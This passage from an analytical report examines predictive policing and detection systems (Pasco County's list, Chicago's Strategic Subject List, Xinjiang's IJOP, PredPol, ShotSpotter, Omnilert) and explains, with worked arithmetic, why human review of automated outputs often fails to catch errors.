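The other two plaintiffs did not allege that deputies had arrested them under the programme. Darlene Deegan, whose son stole to pay for an opioid addiction, received $3,000 in fines for missing house numbers, tall grass and building materials in her yard. Dalanea Taylor was the only plaintiff on the list herself. She had gone to prison as a teenager for burglaries and car thefts. She says that she stayed out of trouble after her release in March 2017, but that deputies kept visiting her until September 2020. Her time on the list had ended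 in 2019.

Some relatives with no previous arrests also went to jail. In October 2019, deputies came to question 14-year-old Da'Marion Allen about a car theft. They arrested his grandmother, saying she had grabbed a deputy, and two relatives who tried to help her. All three denied the accusations. The deputies were investigating a specific crime, so they might have come to the house even if there had been no list.

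### The sheriff's defence and the settlement

The sheriff's office publicly denied that its programme was predictive. It wrote on Facebook that the system was "based SOLELY on an individual's criminal history" and therefore free of bias, according to Florida Politics' *Pasco Sheriff's Office pushes back against allegations of harassment, targeting* (2020). The claim about criminal history seems inconsistent with the manual, which gave weight to suspected offences that were not charged, supposed gang membership and reports in which the person was the victim. The Times found no sign that the programme disproportionately targeted any racial group in the county, which is overwhelmingly white.

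The office also pointed to a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts after 2011. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, so the programme may have had little to do with it. Of the 21 families the reporters interviewed, two were grateful for help with a difficult teenager and another did not mind the visits.

In *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023), the Pasco sheriff's lawyers argued that deputies had a warrant or probable cause for every arrest and that the property citations were correct. They also argued that the list had not legally caused the arrests, even if an arrest would never have happened without it. They said the plaintiffs had to show that a policy or established custom of the office directly produced a violation of their rights, and that the office had no policy requiring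 deputies to arrest people unlawfully.

The plaintiffs hired a statistician to compare how often deputies issued citations at homes linked to people on the list and at other homes. The sheriff's lawyers replied that he could not tell whether the listed person was living at an address, or was even on the list, when deputies wrote the citation. They also said he could not separate visits made because of the list from visits made because a house was known for drug dealing. These objections are fair and would apply to most attempts to measure such a programme from police records.

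The judge had already dismissed the plaintiffs' equal protection claim in March 2022. They argued that the programme had singled them out, but he held that the law recognises no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*.

Most of the remaining claims survived until just before trial. In the *Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the judge found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but that a trial should decide whether deputies had violated the plaintiffs' rights when carrying them out. He barred Heilman from claiming damages for her two arrests because winning them would have implied that her convictions were invalid. He also agreed with an earlier finding that the plaintiffs bore some responsibility for each citation and that no citation or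 arrest "was plainly unjustified".

The case ended in December 2024 with a payment of $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) contains three concessions about the home visits. Police may knock on a stranger's door, as anyone may, without violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, but some of the visits, including visits at night, went beyond that. Visits also interfered "directly and substantially" with the plaintiffs' family relationships, which are protected by the First Amendment, and with liberty interests protected by the Fourteenth. Wilson, writing for the plaintiffs' law firm, presents this as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. The concessions come close to such an admission, but the sheriff denies liability in the same document.

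None of the three concessions concerns an arrest. The sheriff also promised never to return to a similar programme of listing people and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion. By then the promise required little change, since his office had cut the checks from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. In January 2023 the office had begun identifying "focused offenders" instead, without a scoring formula. Deputies may still visit them, but not at random.

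### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared people on a Chicago list with similar people who were not on it. Researchers need such comparisons to learn how a list generally affects the people on it, because a lawsuit can cover only a few families.

In 2013, Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The selection relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later murdered. Local commanders received the names from police headquarters and were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot, but they got little guidance on how.

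The researchers used propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to be listed given their age, criminal record, social ties and other characteristics, to compare listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores. Listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The programme had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate.

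Saunders and her colleagues suggest that some officers used the list, which was meant to protect people, to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The people on the list may instead have committed more shootings than the comparison group, because police had noticed risks that the researchers' data missed. Without random assignment, the researchers cannot rule this out. But people who shoot others are also more likely to be shot, so the listed people would probably also have included more victims than the comparison group, and the researchers did not find that.

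Neither explanation shows whether the arrests were wrongful. A detective can solve a case by starting from the list and then finding other evidence, such as a witness and a gun, but relying on the list alone is the same mistake as relying on a face match alone. Reason's *Predictive Policing or Targeted Harassment?* reports that Chicago had abandoned the programme by January 2020, after critical audits by RAND and the city's inspector general.

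### Detention lists in Xinjiang

The largest known system of this kind is in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and flags people for investigation. Most of the people it flagged never came before a judge, and officials could send them to camps that the government called education and training centres.

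For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials used to work with the platform. The platform could flag a person for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, or leaving their home area without police permission, among other reasons. Officials were then assigned to investigate the person and recorded their findings in a form, including whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should follow up.

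The rules therefore required a human to review every case. Internal bulletins published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *China Cables* (2019) contain the same rule. One orders officials to investigate about 40,000 users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, one by one. If officials could not rule out suspicion, they were to send the person for "training". This reverses the usual burden of proof, because a reviewer who found no evidence either way still had to detain the person.

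Another bulletin covers a single week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Officials may have failed to find some of the remaining third and put others under surveillance, so this share does not show how often they overrode the platform.

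Even a high override rate would have been hard to interpret without information about what happened to officials who overrode the system. The government had ordered them to round up everyone who should be rounded up. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, released more than 7,000 camp inmates, and the authorities prosecuted him for it, according to leaked documents that Ramzy and Buckley of the New York Times reported on in 2019. An official who detained a harmless person faced no comparable risk, so even an honest, well-informed reviewer would have had strong reasons to approve a detention. Pasco's deputies risked an unwelcome transfer rather than prison, but they also had an incentive not to override the forecasts.

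In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture and found that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful behaviour. One woman, whom it calls Ms T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received calls from a foreign number. When researchers dialled the number, her sister answered. The platform had identified the right woman and recorded her calls accurately, so checking her identity and call record would have confirmed the flag.

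### Why these arrests are hard to call wrongful

Evidence like the alibi that cleared Lipps could not have cleared Heilman. She was at home, her door did hit the deputy, and she pleaded guilty. She complains that deputies would not have come to her door so often, or been so ready to arrest her, if her son had not been on a list.

To prove that, she would have to show what would have happened without the list. Deputies sometimes went to the plaintiffs' homes because someone had called for help, and Deegan once called to report her son. Heilman's son was a burglary suspect, and police might have questioned her about his motorbike in any county. Jones has a stronger case. Deputies seem very unlikely to have arrested a father over a teenager's cigarette if they had not already been trying to reach his son, and Rodgers has said as much. Few people in Jones's position will have a former officer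 who can explain why police arrested them.

If Chicago's list really did make an arrest for a shooting 2.88 times as likely, then roughly 65% of those arrests would not have happened without it, but nobody could say which ones. Each arrested person's file would describe a particular shooting and the evidence for it, and the list might not appear there.

The law makes it even harder to link a forecast to a wrongful arrest. An arrest with probable cause is generally lawful, whatever drew the officer's attention, and a guilty plea usually rules out a later claim for damages. Some people may plead guilty to avoid waiting in jail rather than because they are guilty. Many arrests that follow a forecast fit neither kind of wrongful arrest, since police arrested the intended person and had lawful grounds. A ban on the forecast itself, like the EU's ban on certain crime predictions, avoids the need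 to prove the link in each case.

A more careful check of the list would not have prevented these arrests. A reviewer could have confirmed that Jones's son had the arrests on his record and that his points were added correctly, and Jones himself had no score to correct. The check would have caught clerical errors, such as a burglary committed by someone with the same name, but these families mainly complained about how deputies acted on a correct entry.

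A useful review would have come later and asked different questions, such as why deputies were returning to a house for the tenth time, or whether they would have cited a neighbour whose grass was in the same condition. The reviewer would also have needed the authority to stop the visits. When residents asked deputies to stop coming, the deputies said the programme required the visits.

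## Arrests after forecasts and alerts about places

Unlike the deputies in Pasco County, who knew whose door they were going to, an officer who goes to a street corner because of a forecast map or an alert usually doesn't have a suspect's name and may not have a description. The officer therefore suspects whoever is there.

### How PredPol turned crime reports into boxes

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crime was likely. According to Al-Sibai's *Study Finds That Police "Crime Predicting" AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes*, its software used records of past crimes and an algorithm similar to those that predict earthquake aftershocks. In a model of this kind, each recorded crime raises the estimated risk nearby, and the effect fades with time and distance. A street with three burglaries last week therefore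 ranks above one with three last year.

Officers received the results as a list of boxes on a map, each about 500 feet on a side and labelled with a date, a police shift and a type of crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the software produced 80 boxes a day.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared Plainfield's boxes with the crimes later reported there. Geolitica said that patrols in its boxes deterred crime, so a visited box with no crime could be either a wrong prediction or a success. The reporters had found Geolitica's predictions for 38 jurisdictions on an unsecured server, but only Plainfield gave them enough records of police visits to tell the two apart. Officials there said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols and that any visit to a box was a coincidence. Officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes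 predicted between late February and mid-December 2018, so nearly all of the boxes could be used to test the forecasts alone.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes that matched a prediction | Share of predictions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,766 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The last column makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in that period, so even if each had fallen in its own box, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have matched. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that matched a prediction, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The reporters judged this slightly better than random guessing. They had enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which made matches more likely. On the other hand, they could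 count only reported crimes.

Police officers already have some idea of where crime happens. Crime is concentrated in a few places, and in Seattle half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which once used the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. To be useful, a forecast would have to predict crime better than those officers do.

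For a person standing in a box, though, the low match rate matters most. Even in the boxes for robbery and assault, about 994 out of 1,000 predictions had no matching report during the almost 12-hour shift. A box may be a sensible reason for police to drive down a street, but it gives them almost no evidence about anyone there.

### Why nobody has traced an arrest to a box

No publicly known case firmly connects the arrest of a named innocent person to a map of predicted crime. Showing such a link would require the prediction, a record that an officer went to the predicted location because of it, and the officer's reason for stopping that person. Most departments told The Markup that they did not have records of these visits or that the records were not public. An arrest report also need not mention the map.

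The available statistics do not show whether predictions led to extra arrests. The Markup also obtained arrest records from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This could mean that the predictions caused few extra arrests, that officers ignored them, as in Plainfield, or that officers patrolled the same streets every day regardless. Plainfield's 23,760 predictions covered only about 360 locations, an average of 66 predictions each.

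Across the 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. This could be partly because white victims are less likely than Black or Hispanic victims to report a crime to the police.

Police activity can then reinforce the pattern. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and residents report about 40 in each. One month, by chance, the police record 44 in the first and 40 in the second, so the software assigns a patrol to the first. The officers there make arrests for ten offences that no resident would have reported. The next month's records show about 50 offences in the first and 40 in the second, although people in both are behaving as before, and the patrol goes back. The false gap stays at about ten with one patrol, but it grows if commanders respond to the higher figure by adding patrols.

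The strength of this feedback depends on who discovers the crime. Victims usually report burglaries and stolen cars themselves, so an extra patrol adds few records. Officers find most drug possession and many illegal guns by stopping and searching people, so the feedback affects forecasts of those offences much more. Most of Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield concerned robbery, assault and burglary, which probably limited the feedback, but Geolitica also predicted gun crime.

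Plainfield's data cannot show whether feedback occurred. Officers visited 81 of the boxes for robbery, assault or burglary, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them, but at the match rates in the table, the expected number of matches was well below one.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. By then SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, had hired Geolitica's engineers and begun moving Geolitica's customers to its own similar product.

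### ShotSpotter's reviewers

ShotSpotter's software locates each suspected gunshot from the times and angles at which the sound reached different microphones. A company employee, whom ShotSpotter calls an acoustic expert, then listens to the recording and can reject the alert or confirm it as gunfire. The reviewer can also note that there seem to be several shooters or an automatic weapon. Fireworks are the main difficulty because they make a similar sharp noise that carries about as far.

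In Chicago, a police analyst passed each confirmed alert to the city's dispatch office, which sent officers immediately. Some officers also received alerts on their phones. The reviewer's judgement about the sound was therefore the main check before police arrived, and it could not establish who had fired or whether people at the scene were involved.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined police responses to ShotSpotter alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts that reviewers had confirmed. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of these alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 for which police recorded an outcome. At least 1,056 alerts led to a documented stop of one or more people.

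SoundThinking disputes the usual reading of these figures in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, arguing that an alert can be right even if officers find nothing, because a gunman may pick up his shell casings and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. Citing the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics, the company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years. It also says its alerts led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911.

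An empty street proves neither that an alert was false, as SoundThinking rightly says, nor that there was gunfire. The company does not explain how the consultancy classified such cases, which weakens its own figure. If the 0.5% rate held in Chicago, about 250 of the alerts were false. Another 4,556 had evidence of a crime. That leaves about 45,000 alerts for which neither figure is independent proof of what made the noise.

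This uncertainty matters more because alerts can also influence officers who are not answering them. When the inspector general's staff searched the written accounts of stops for mentions of ShotSpotter, they found another 1,366 stops that they could not match to any confirmed alert. In a sample, many officers had referred to the general volume of alerts in the area. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in places with frequent alerts. In effect, those officers were using old alerts to make their own forecasts about places. No reviewer could have corrected these forecasts, because there was no particular recording to listen to.

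### The case of Michael Williams

On 31 May 2020, during the unrest that followed the police murder of George Floyd, 65-year-old Michael Williams gave a neighbour, Safarian Herring, a lift through Chicago. Someone shot and killed Herring during the drive. Williams said the bullet had come from outside, through an open window. Police decided that Williams had fired it inside the car, and arrested him almost three months after the shooting.

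Prosecutors used ShotSpotter audio as critical evidence for the murder charge, according to the Associated Press report in CBS News' *Lawsuit*. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* explains that Chicago's contract with the company included a warning that the sensors could not in most cases be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings. A reviewer listening for gunfire could correctly confirm a shot but still be unable to tell whether it came from inside or outside a car, which the prosecution needed to establish.

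Williams asked the criminal court for a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accepted the method. Three community groups, Brighton Park Neighborhood Council, Lucy Parsons Labs and Organized Communities Against Deportations, backed him in their *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021). In July 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail, prosecutors told the judge that they did not have enough evidence, and the judge dismissed the charge.

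SoundThinking (2026) takes credit for his release. The company says that when it learned of the theory about a shot inside the car, it told prosecutors that the acoustic evidence did not support that theory. It also points out that the alert did not lead to an arrest at the scene and that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. This is a reasonable defence of the sensors, but it also means that the people who best understood the limits of the evidence intervened only after police and prosecutors had used it to build a murder case.

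Williams sued the city in July 2022. The *Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022) also proposed a class of everyone whom Chicago officers had stopped, or would stop, while responding to an alert. Mayor Brandon Johnson switched the system off in September 2024, over the objections of the City Council. In August 2025 the city agreed to pay $90,000 to two other men who said officers had improperly stopped them because of alerts. Williams accepted the city's offer of a $500,000 judgment in early 2026, which includes no finding that his claims were valid. No court has ruled on whether his arrest was lawful, and nobody has established who killed Herring.

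### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers pointed guns at him minutes later and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

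The school district uses Omnilert, software that scans images from its existing security cameras for guns. It had flagged something in Allen's hand. A company spokesperson attributed the mistake to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education mainly blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand.

At least two sets of people looked at the pictures. Omnilert's own monitoring staff examined the alert and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. The district's safety staff then did what human reviewers are supposed to do. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) is short:

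| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a safe schools facilitator with the county police review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The principal had received the alert by text, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came in a separate text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. The principal tried to contact the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner.

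Under the district's rules, the principal had no part in deciding whether to call the police. Administrators received alerts for information only and were supposed to take any concern to the central safety office. But a picture of what looked like a boy with a gun gave the principal a strong reason to act, and a phone call was enough to bypass the reviewers. The officers responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

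Ten people in the police department had received the original notification, and one of the three reviewers worked with the police. So 17 minutes before the first officer reached the school, someone connected to the department knew there was no threat. The review was quick and correct, but it did not help Allen because the officers who drew their guns did not receive the result. A call from the precinct to the safety office might have made a difference.

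The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app rather than text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district could not produce attendance records for the training it said it had given before switching the system on. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that schools lose control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

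Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they allege unlawful stops and searches and want the court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The court has not yet ruled.

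### What audits of alerts can show

In the Kenwood case, an alert from a gun-detecting camera brought armed police to a school, but the inspector general's wider figures suggest that this is not routine. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software first picked out, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects, about 400 alerts reached the schools and fewer than four required a call. The schools received thousands of alerts, so if reviewers had passed every one on to the police, officers would have been sent there thousands of times.

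The students' complaint describes the same figures as a false positive rate above 99%. This overstates the rate, as Matthews notes, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. Chicago's 9.1% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Auditors can count the alerts that led to a recorded crime or a police response, but someone still has to decide how many of the others were mistakes.

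A count of alerts also leaves out the guns that the system missed. A student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the gunman's pistol. A district that raised the software's threshold to reduce false alarms would risk missing more guns.

Audits could help settle whether alerts fall more heavily on some groups, but only if they compare false alerts across schools and students. Maryland's inspector general found no bias, reasoning that Omnilert detects objects and does not use a person's race or gender. Software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it works poorly with dark clothing or in dim light. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys. Testing the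 software could not answer that question.

The findings of even a good audit depend on which records it covers. Chicago's inspector general linked stops to alerts mainly through shared event numbers. That method could easily miss Williams's arrest, which came months after the alert and whose report, according to SoundThinking, did not mention the sensors. An audit of the Omnilert log alone would mistakenly count the Kenwood alert as a success, because reviewers cancelled it within two minutes and nobody took any further action in that system.

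## Why a second look can fail to catch errors

At Kenwood High School, reviewers recognised a false alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. In the face recognition cases, the failure came earlier, when people looked at a wrong match and approved it. Simple arithmetic shows how often this can happen even when reviewers are careful.

### A thousand face searches

In an invented example, police run 1,000 face recognition searches, and a reviewer looks only at the top candidate in each. The offender is in the database in 400 of the searches, and the software ranks him first in 380 of those. In the other 620 searches, the top candidate is innocent.

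The reviewer accepts 90% of the 380 correct candidates, or 342 people. If the reviewer also rejects 95% of the 620 innocent candidates, the other 31 are approved, and about 8% of the approved candidates are the wrong person. The software picked the innocent candidates because they look like the offender, so they are harder to reject than random strangers, for whom a 95% rejection rate might be realistic. If the resemblance cuts the rejection rate to 60%, the reviewer approves 248 innocent people, and 42% of the approvals are wrong.

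The department then adds a second reviewer, who knows a colleague has already approved each candidate. The second reviewer rejects 10% of the wrong candidates and 2% of the right ones, so 40% of the remaining approvals are wrong.

| Who checks the top candidate | Innocent people approved | Offenders approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 620 | 380 | 62% |
| One reviewer, who rejects 95% of innocent candidates | 31 | 342 | 8% |
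| One reviewer, who rejects 60% of innocent candidates | 248 | 342 | 42% |
| The 60% reviewer, then a second who knows of the first approval | 223 | 335 | 40% |
| The 60% reviewer, then an equally good second whose errors are independent | 99 | 308 | 24% |

Even the weak first review is worth having, since 62% of the candidates would be wrong without it. The second review adds little because it mostly repeats the first. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations of people and AI agents, gives each AI reviewer a fixed probability of copying an earlier decision. The same idea fits the human reviewers in the example well, since the second behaves like someone who copies the first approval five times out of six and otherwise judges as well as the first. In the model, copying has no effect if reviewers commit to their own judgement in private.

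Hiding the first approval would probably not bring the share of wrong approvals down to 24%, though, because both reviewers would still be comparing the same two photographs. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes an experiment by Dowsett and colleagues in which people worked in pairs to match faces. This helped, but the pairs were limited by their better member or did worse than two people with independent errors should have.

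### Why people and software make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated when a second checker is more likely than usual to misjudge the cases that the first misjudged. Face recognition searches produce correlated errors because the software's worst mistakes involve people who really do look alike.

Edakoth and colleagues measured this effect. At the loosest settings, which allow between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, their untrained volunteers accepted 8.5% of the software's false matches. At the strictest settings, which allow between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. For the hardest pairs, the acceptance rate also varied almost twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. A police force choosing between two equally accurate products might do better with the one whose mistakes people can spot more easily.

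A strict setting is still safer overall than a looser one. Reviewers miss two and a half times as large a share of its false matches, but it produces only about a hundredth as many, so far fewer get past review.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder in the same way. Argueta and colleagues describe work by Clothier and others that compared older face recognition software with newer, more accurate software. The newer software's candidate lists contained more convincing lookalikes. People using those lists were less likely to pick the right person when he was on the list, and less likely to reject every candidate when he wasn't.

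### When review makes decisions better

A reviewer can also reject an output that was right. Whether review helps on balance depends on three rates. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. If each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the final error rate is

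*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer misses and those the reviewer creates. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they create. This happens when *e·h* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the algorithm's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes.

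Suppose an algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer overrides 40% of its errors and 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but wrongly overrides about 28 of the 950 correct outputs. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85% because correct outputs outnumber errors 19 to one, while the reviewer is only about 13 times as likely to override an error as a correct output.

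Rearranging the condition shows that review would help with any tool that was wrong more often than *f* / (*h* + *f*), or about 7% of the time for this reviewer. In the invented face searches, where the top candidate was wrong 62% of the time, even the weak first reviewer would cut the error rate to about 29%, counting rejected offenders as errors.

Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues rejected 79% of the false matches at the strictest setting, but also 33% of the true ones. A reviewer with those rates would do more harm than good unless at least 29% of the matches were wrong. The 33% is probably too high for ordinary cases, because the researchers chose true pairs that the software had rated as relatively unalike and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. They also showed each volunteer three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have encouraged rejections.

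Arresting an innocent person is usually worse than losing a good lead, but the calculations so far have weighted the two mistakes equally. If a wrongful arrest is *k* times as bad, review is worthwhile when *k·e·h* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. For the reviewer who raised the error rate to 5.85%, *k* only has to be a little over 1.4, so many people would still want that review before an arrest.

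*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the cost of reviewers' time in a rule for deciding when a person should check text that software has read from a document. Suppose the software's reading is correct with probability *q*, an error causes a loss of *L*, and a review costs *c* and leaves an error with probability *r*. Review then lowers the expected loss only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If *q* is 95% and *r* is 5.85%, review doesn't lower the expected loss even when *c* is zero. According to the paper, the rule may also need to account for correlated errors and differences in reviewers' skill in practice.

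### Why telling reviewers to object more is not enough

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually catch more errors and also reject more correct outputs, so *h* and *f* rise together. Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how much evidence the reviewer demands before objecting. Signal detection theory, a psychological model of how people judge uncertain evidence, treats these two factors separately.

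*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for how much evidence a reviewer should ideally require before objecting to an output. If 5% of outputs are wrong, and objecting to a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one.

Weak evidence rarely reaches that standard. Suppose a reviewer can tell true from false matches as well as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers could at the strictest setting, and that impressions of similarity follow bell curves. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, this reviewer can lower the error rate only to about 4.9%, by catching about 4% of the errors. If approving a false match were 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the same reviewer should object much more often, catching about 73% of the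 errors but also rejecting about 27% of the correct matches.

Reviewers who rarely override a tool may therefore be responding sensibly to its accuracy and the poor evidence they have, rather than being lazy. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct matches, they need better evidence or more skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described an early version of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people watched for faults. Companies installed the computers because they did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to check the computers' work. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If a computer makes the decision because human judgement is not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator should prevail when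 they disagree.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people lose skills they do not use. An operator who has spent months watching a reliable machine may be out of practice when it fails, so operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training. Requiring operators to keep a written log was a common way to make them pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a supervisor can sign an approval form without taking in what it says.

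Her argument applies best to a person who has the same information as the computer and little time to use it. Plant operators may have only minutes or seconds to respond to a fault. The Fargo detective who misidentified Angela Lipps had weeks and could have looked for evidence that face recognition systems don't use.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer has to notice an error and then act on it. Someone who notices 80% of errors but acts on half of those has an *h* of 40%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the task similarly. Reviewers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do so. Pasco County's deputies, for example, lacked the authority to stop visiting Rio Wojtecki.

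Many reviewers have no independent information. A supervisor who compares the same two photographs as the software can do little more than repeat its comparison, however long the supervisor takes. A time sheet from the suspect's job could reveal a mistake that the photographs cannot.

Many outputs also come without reasons. Bainbridge noted that operators who disagree with a computer need to trace its steps to find the source of the disagreement. She therefore thought the computer should use methods, and work at a speed, that people can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. An analyst could check a Pasco County score by adding up the points again, but a similarity score from a neural network does not show whether the jaw, the eyes or the lighting produced it. Some systems generate explanations, but according to Gaube and colleagues these do not guarantee that people understand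 the system or intervene reliably.

The output can also influence the reviewer's judgement through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, then showed them a face recognition system's answer and asked again. When the system was wrong, the participants' accuracy fell, so some must have abandoned a correct answer. Unlike a detective, they could not look at the photographs again. In earlier research that Hua and colleagues review, answers attributed to another person also swayed people, so a colleague's answer, as well as the software's, may anchor a second reviewer.

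Rare errors may be harder to notice. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants looked for pairs of photographs that showed different people. They missed 25% of these mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were, so *h* in the formula fell from 75% to about 50% although the task was the same. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with fingerprints in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*. People who mostly see matching pairs more often call a non-matching pair a match, an error that can implicate an innocent person.

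The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other face-matching studies that found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare. In *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was less common. Most top candidates in the invented face searches are innocent, so a reviewer might miss offenders instead. Rarity is a greater threat to review when the tool is accurate, because a reviewer may approve dozens of correct outputs before seeing a wrong one.

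Fatigue and time pressure can make all of this worse. Bainbridge, citing earlier research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found that people matched faces less accurately when they had to average four seconds or less per pair. The longer they worked, the more they tended to answer that two photographs showed the same person. Few detectives have to decide in four seconds, so these figures are more relevant to live cameras and border checks. In an investigation, the pressure is more likely to come from a heavy caseload, which leads a detective to skip a phone call.

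### Blame and the moral crumple zone

A reviewer who suspects an error may still approve the output if objecting is personally risky. Someone who overrides a correct match is individually responsible for letting the offender go, but can blame a mistaken approval on the software and everyone else who accepted the match.

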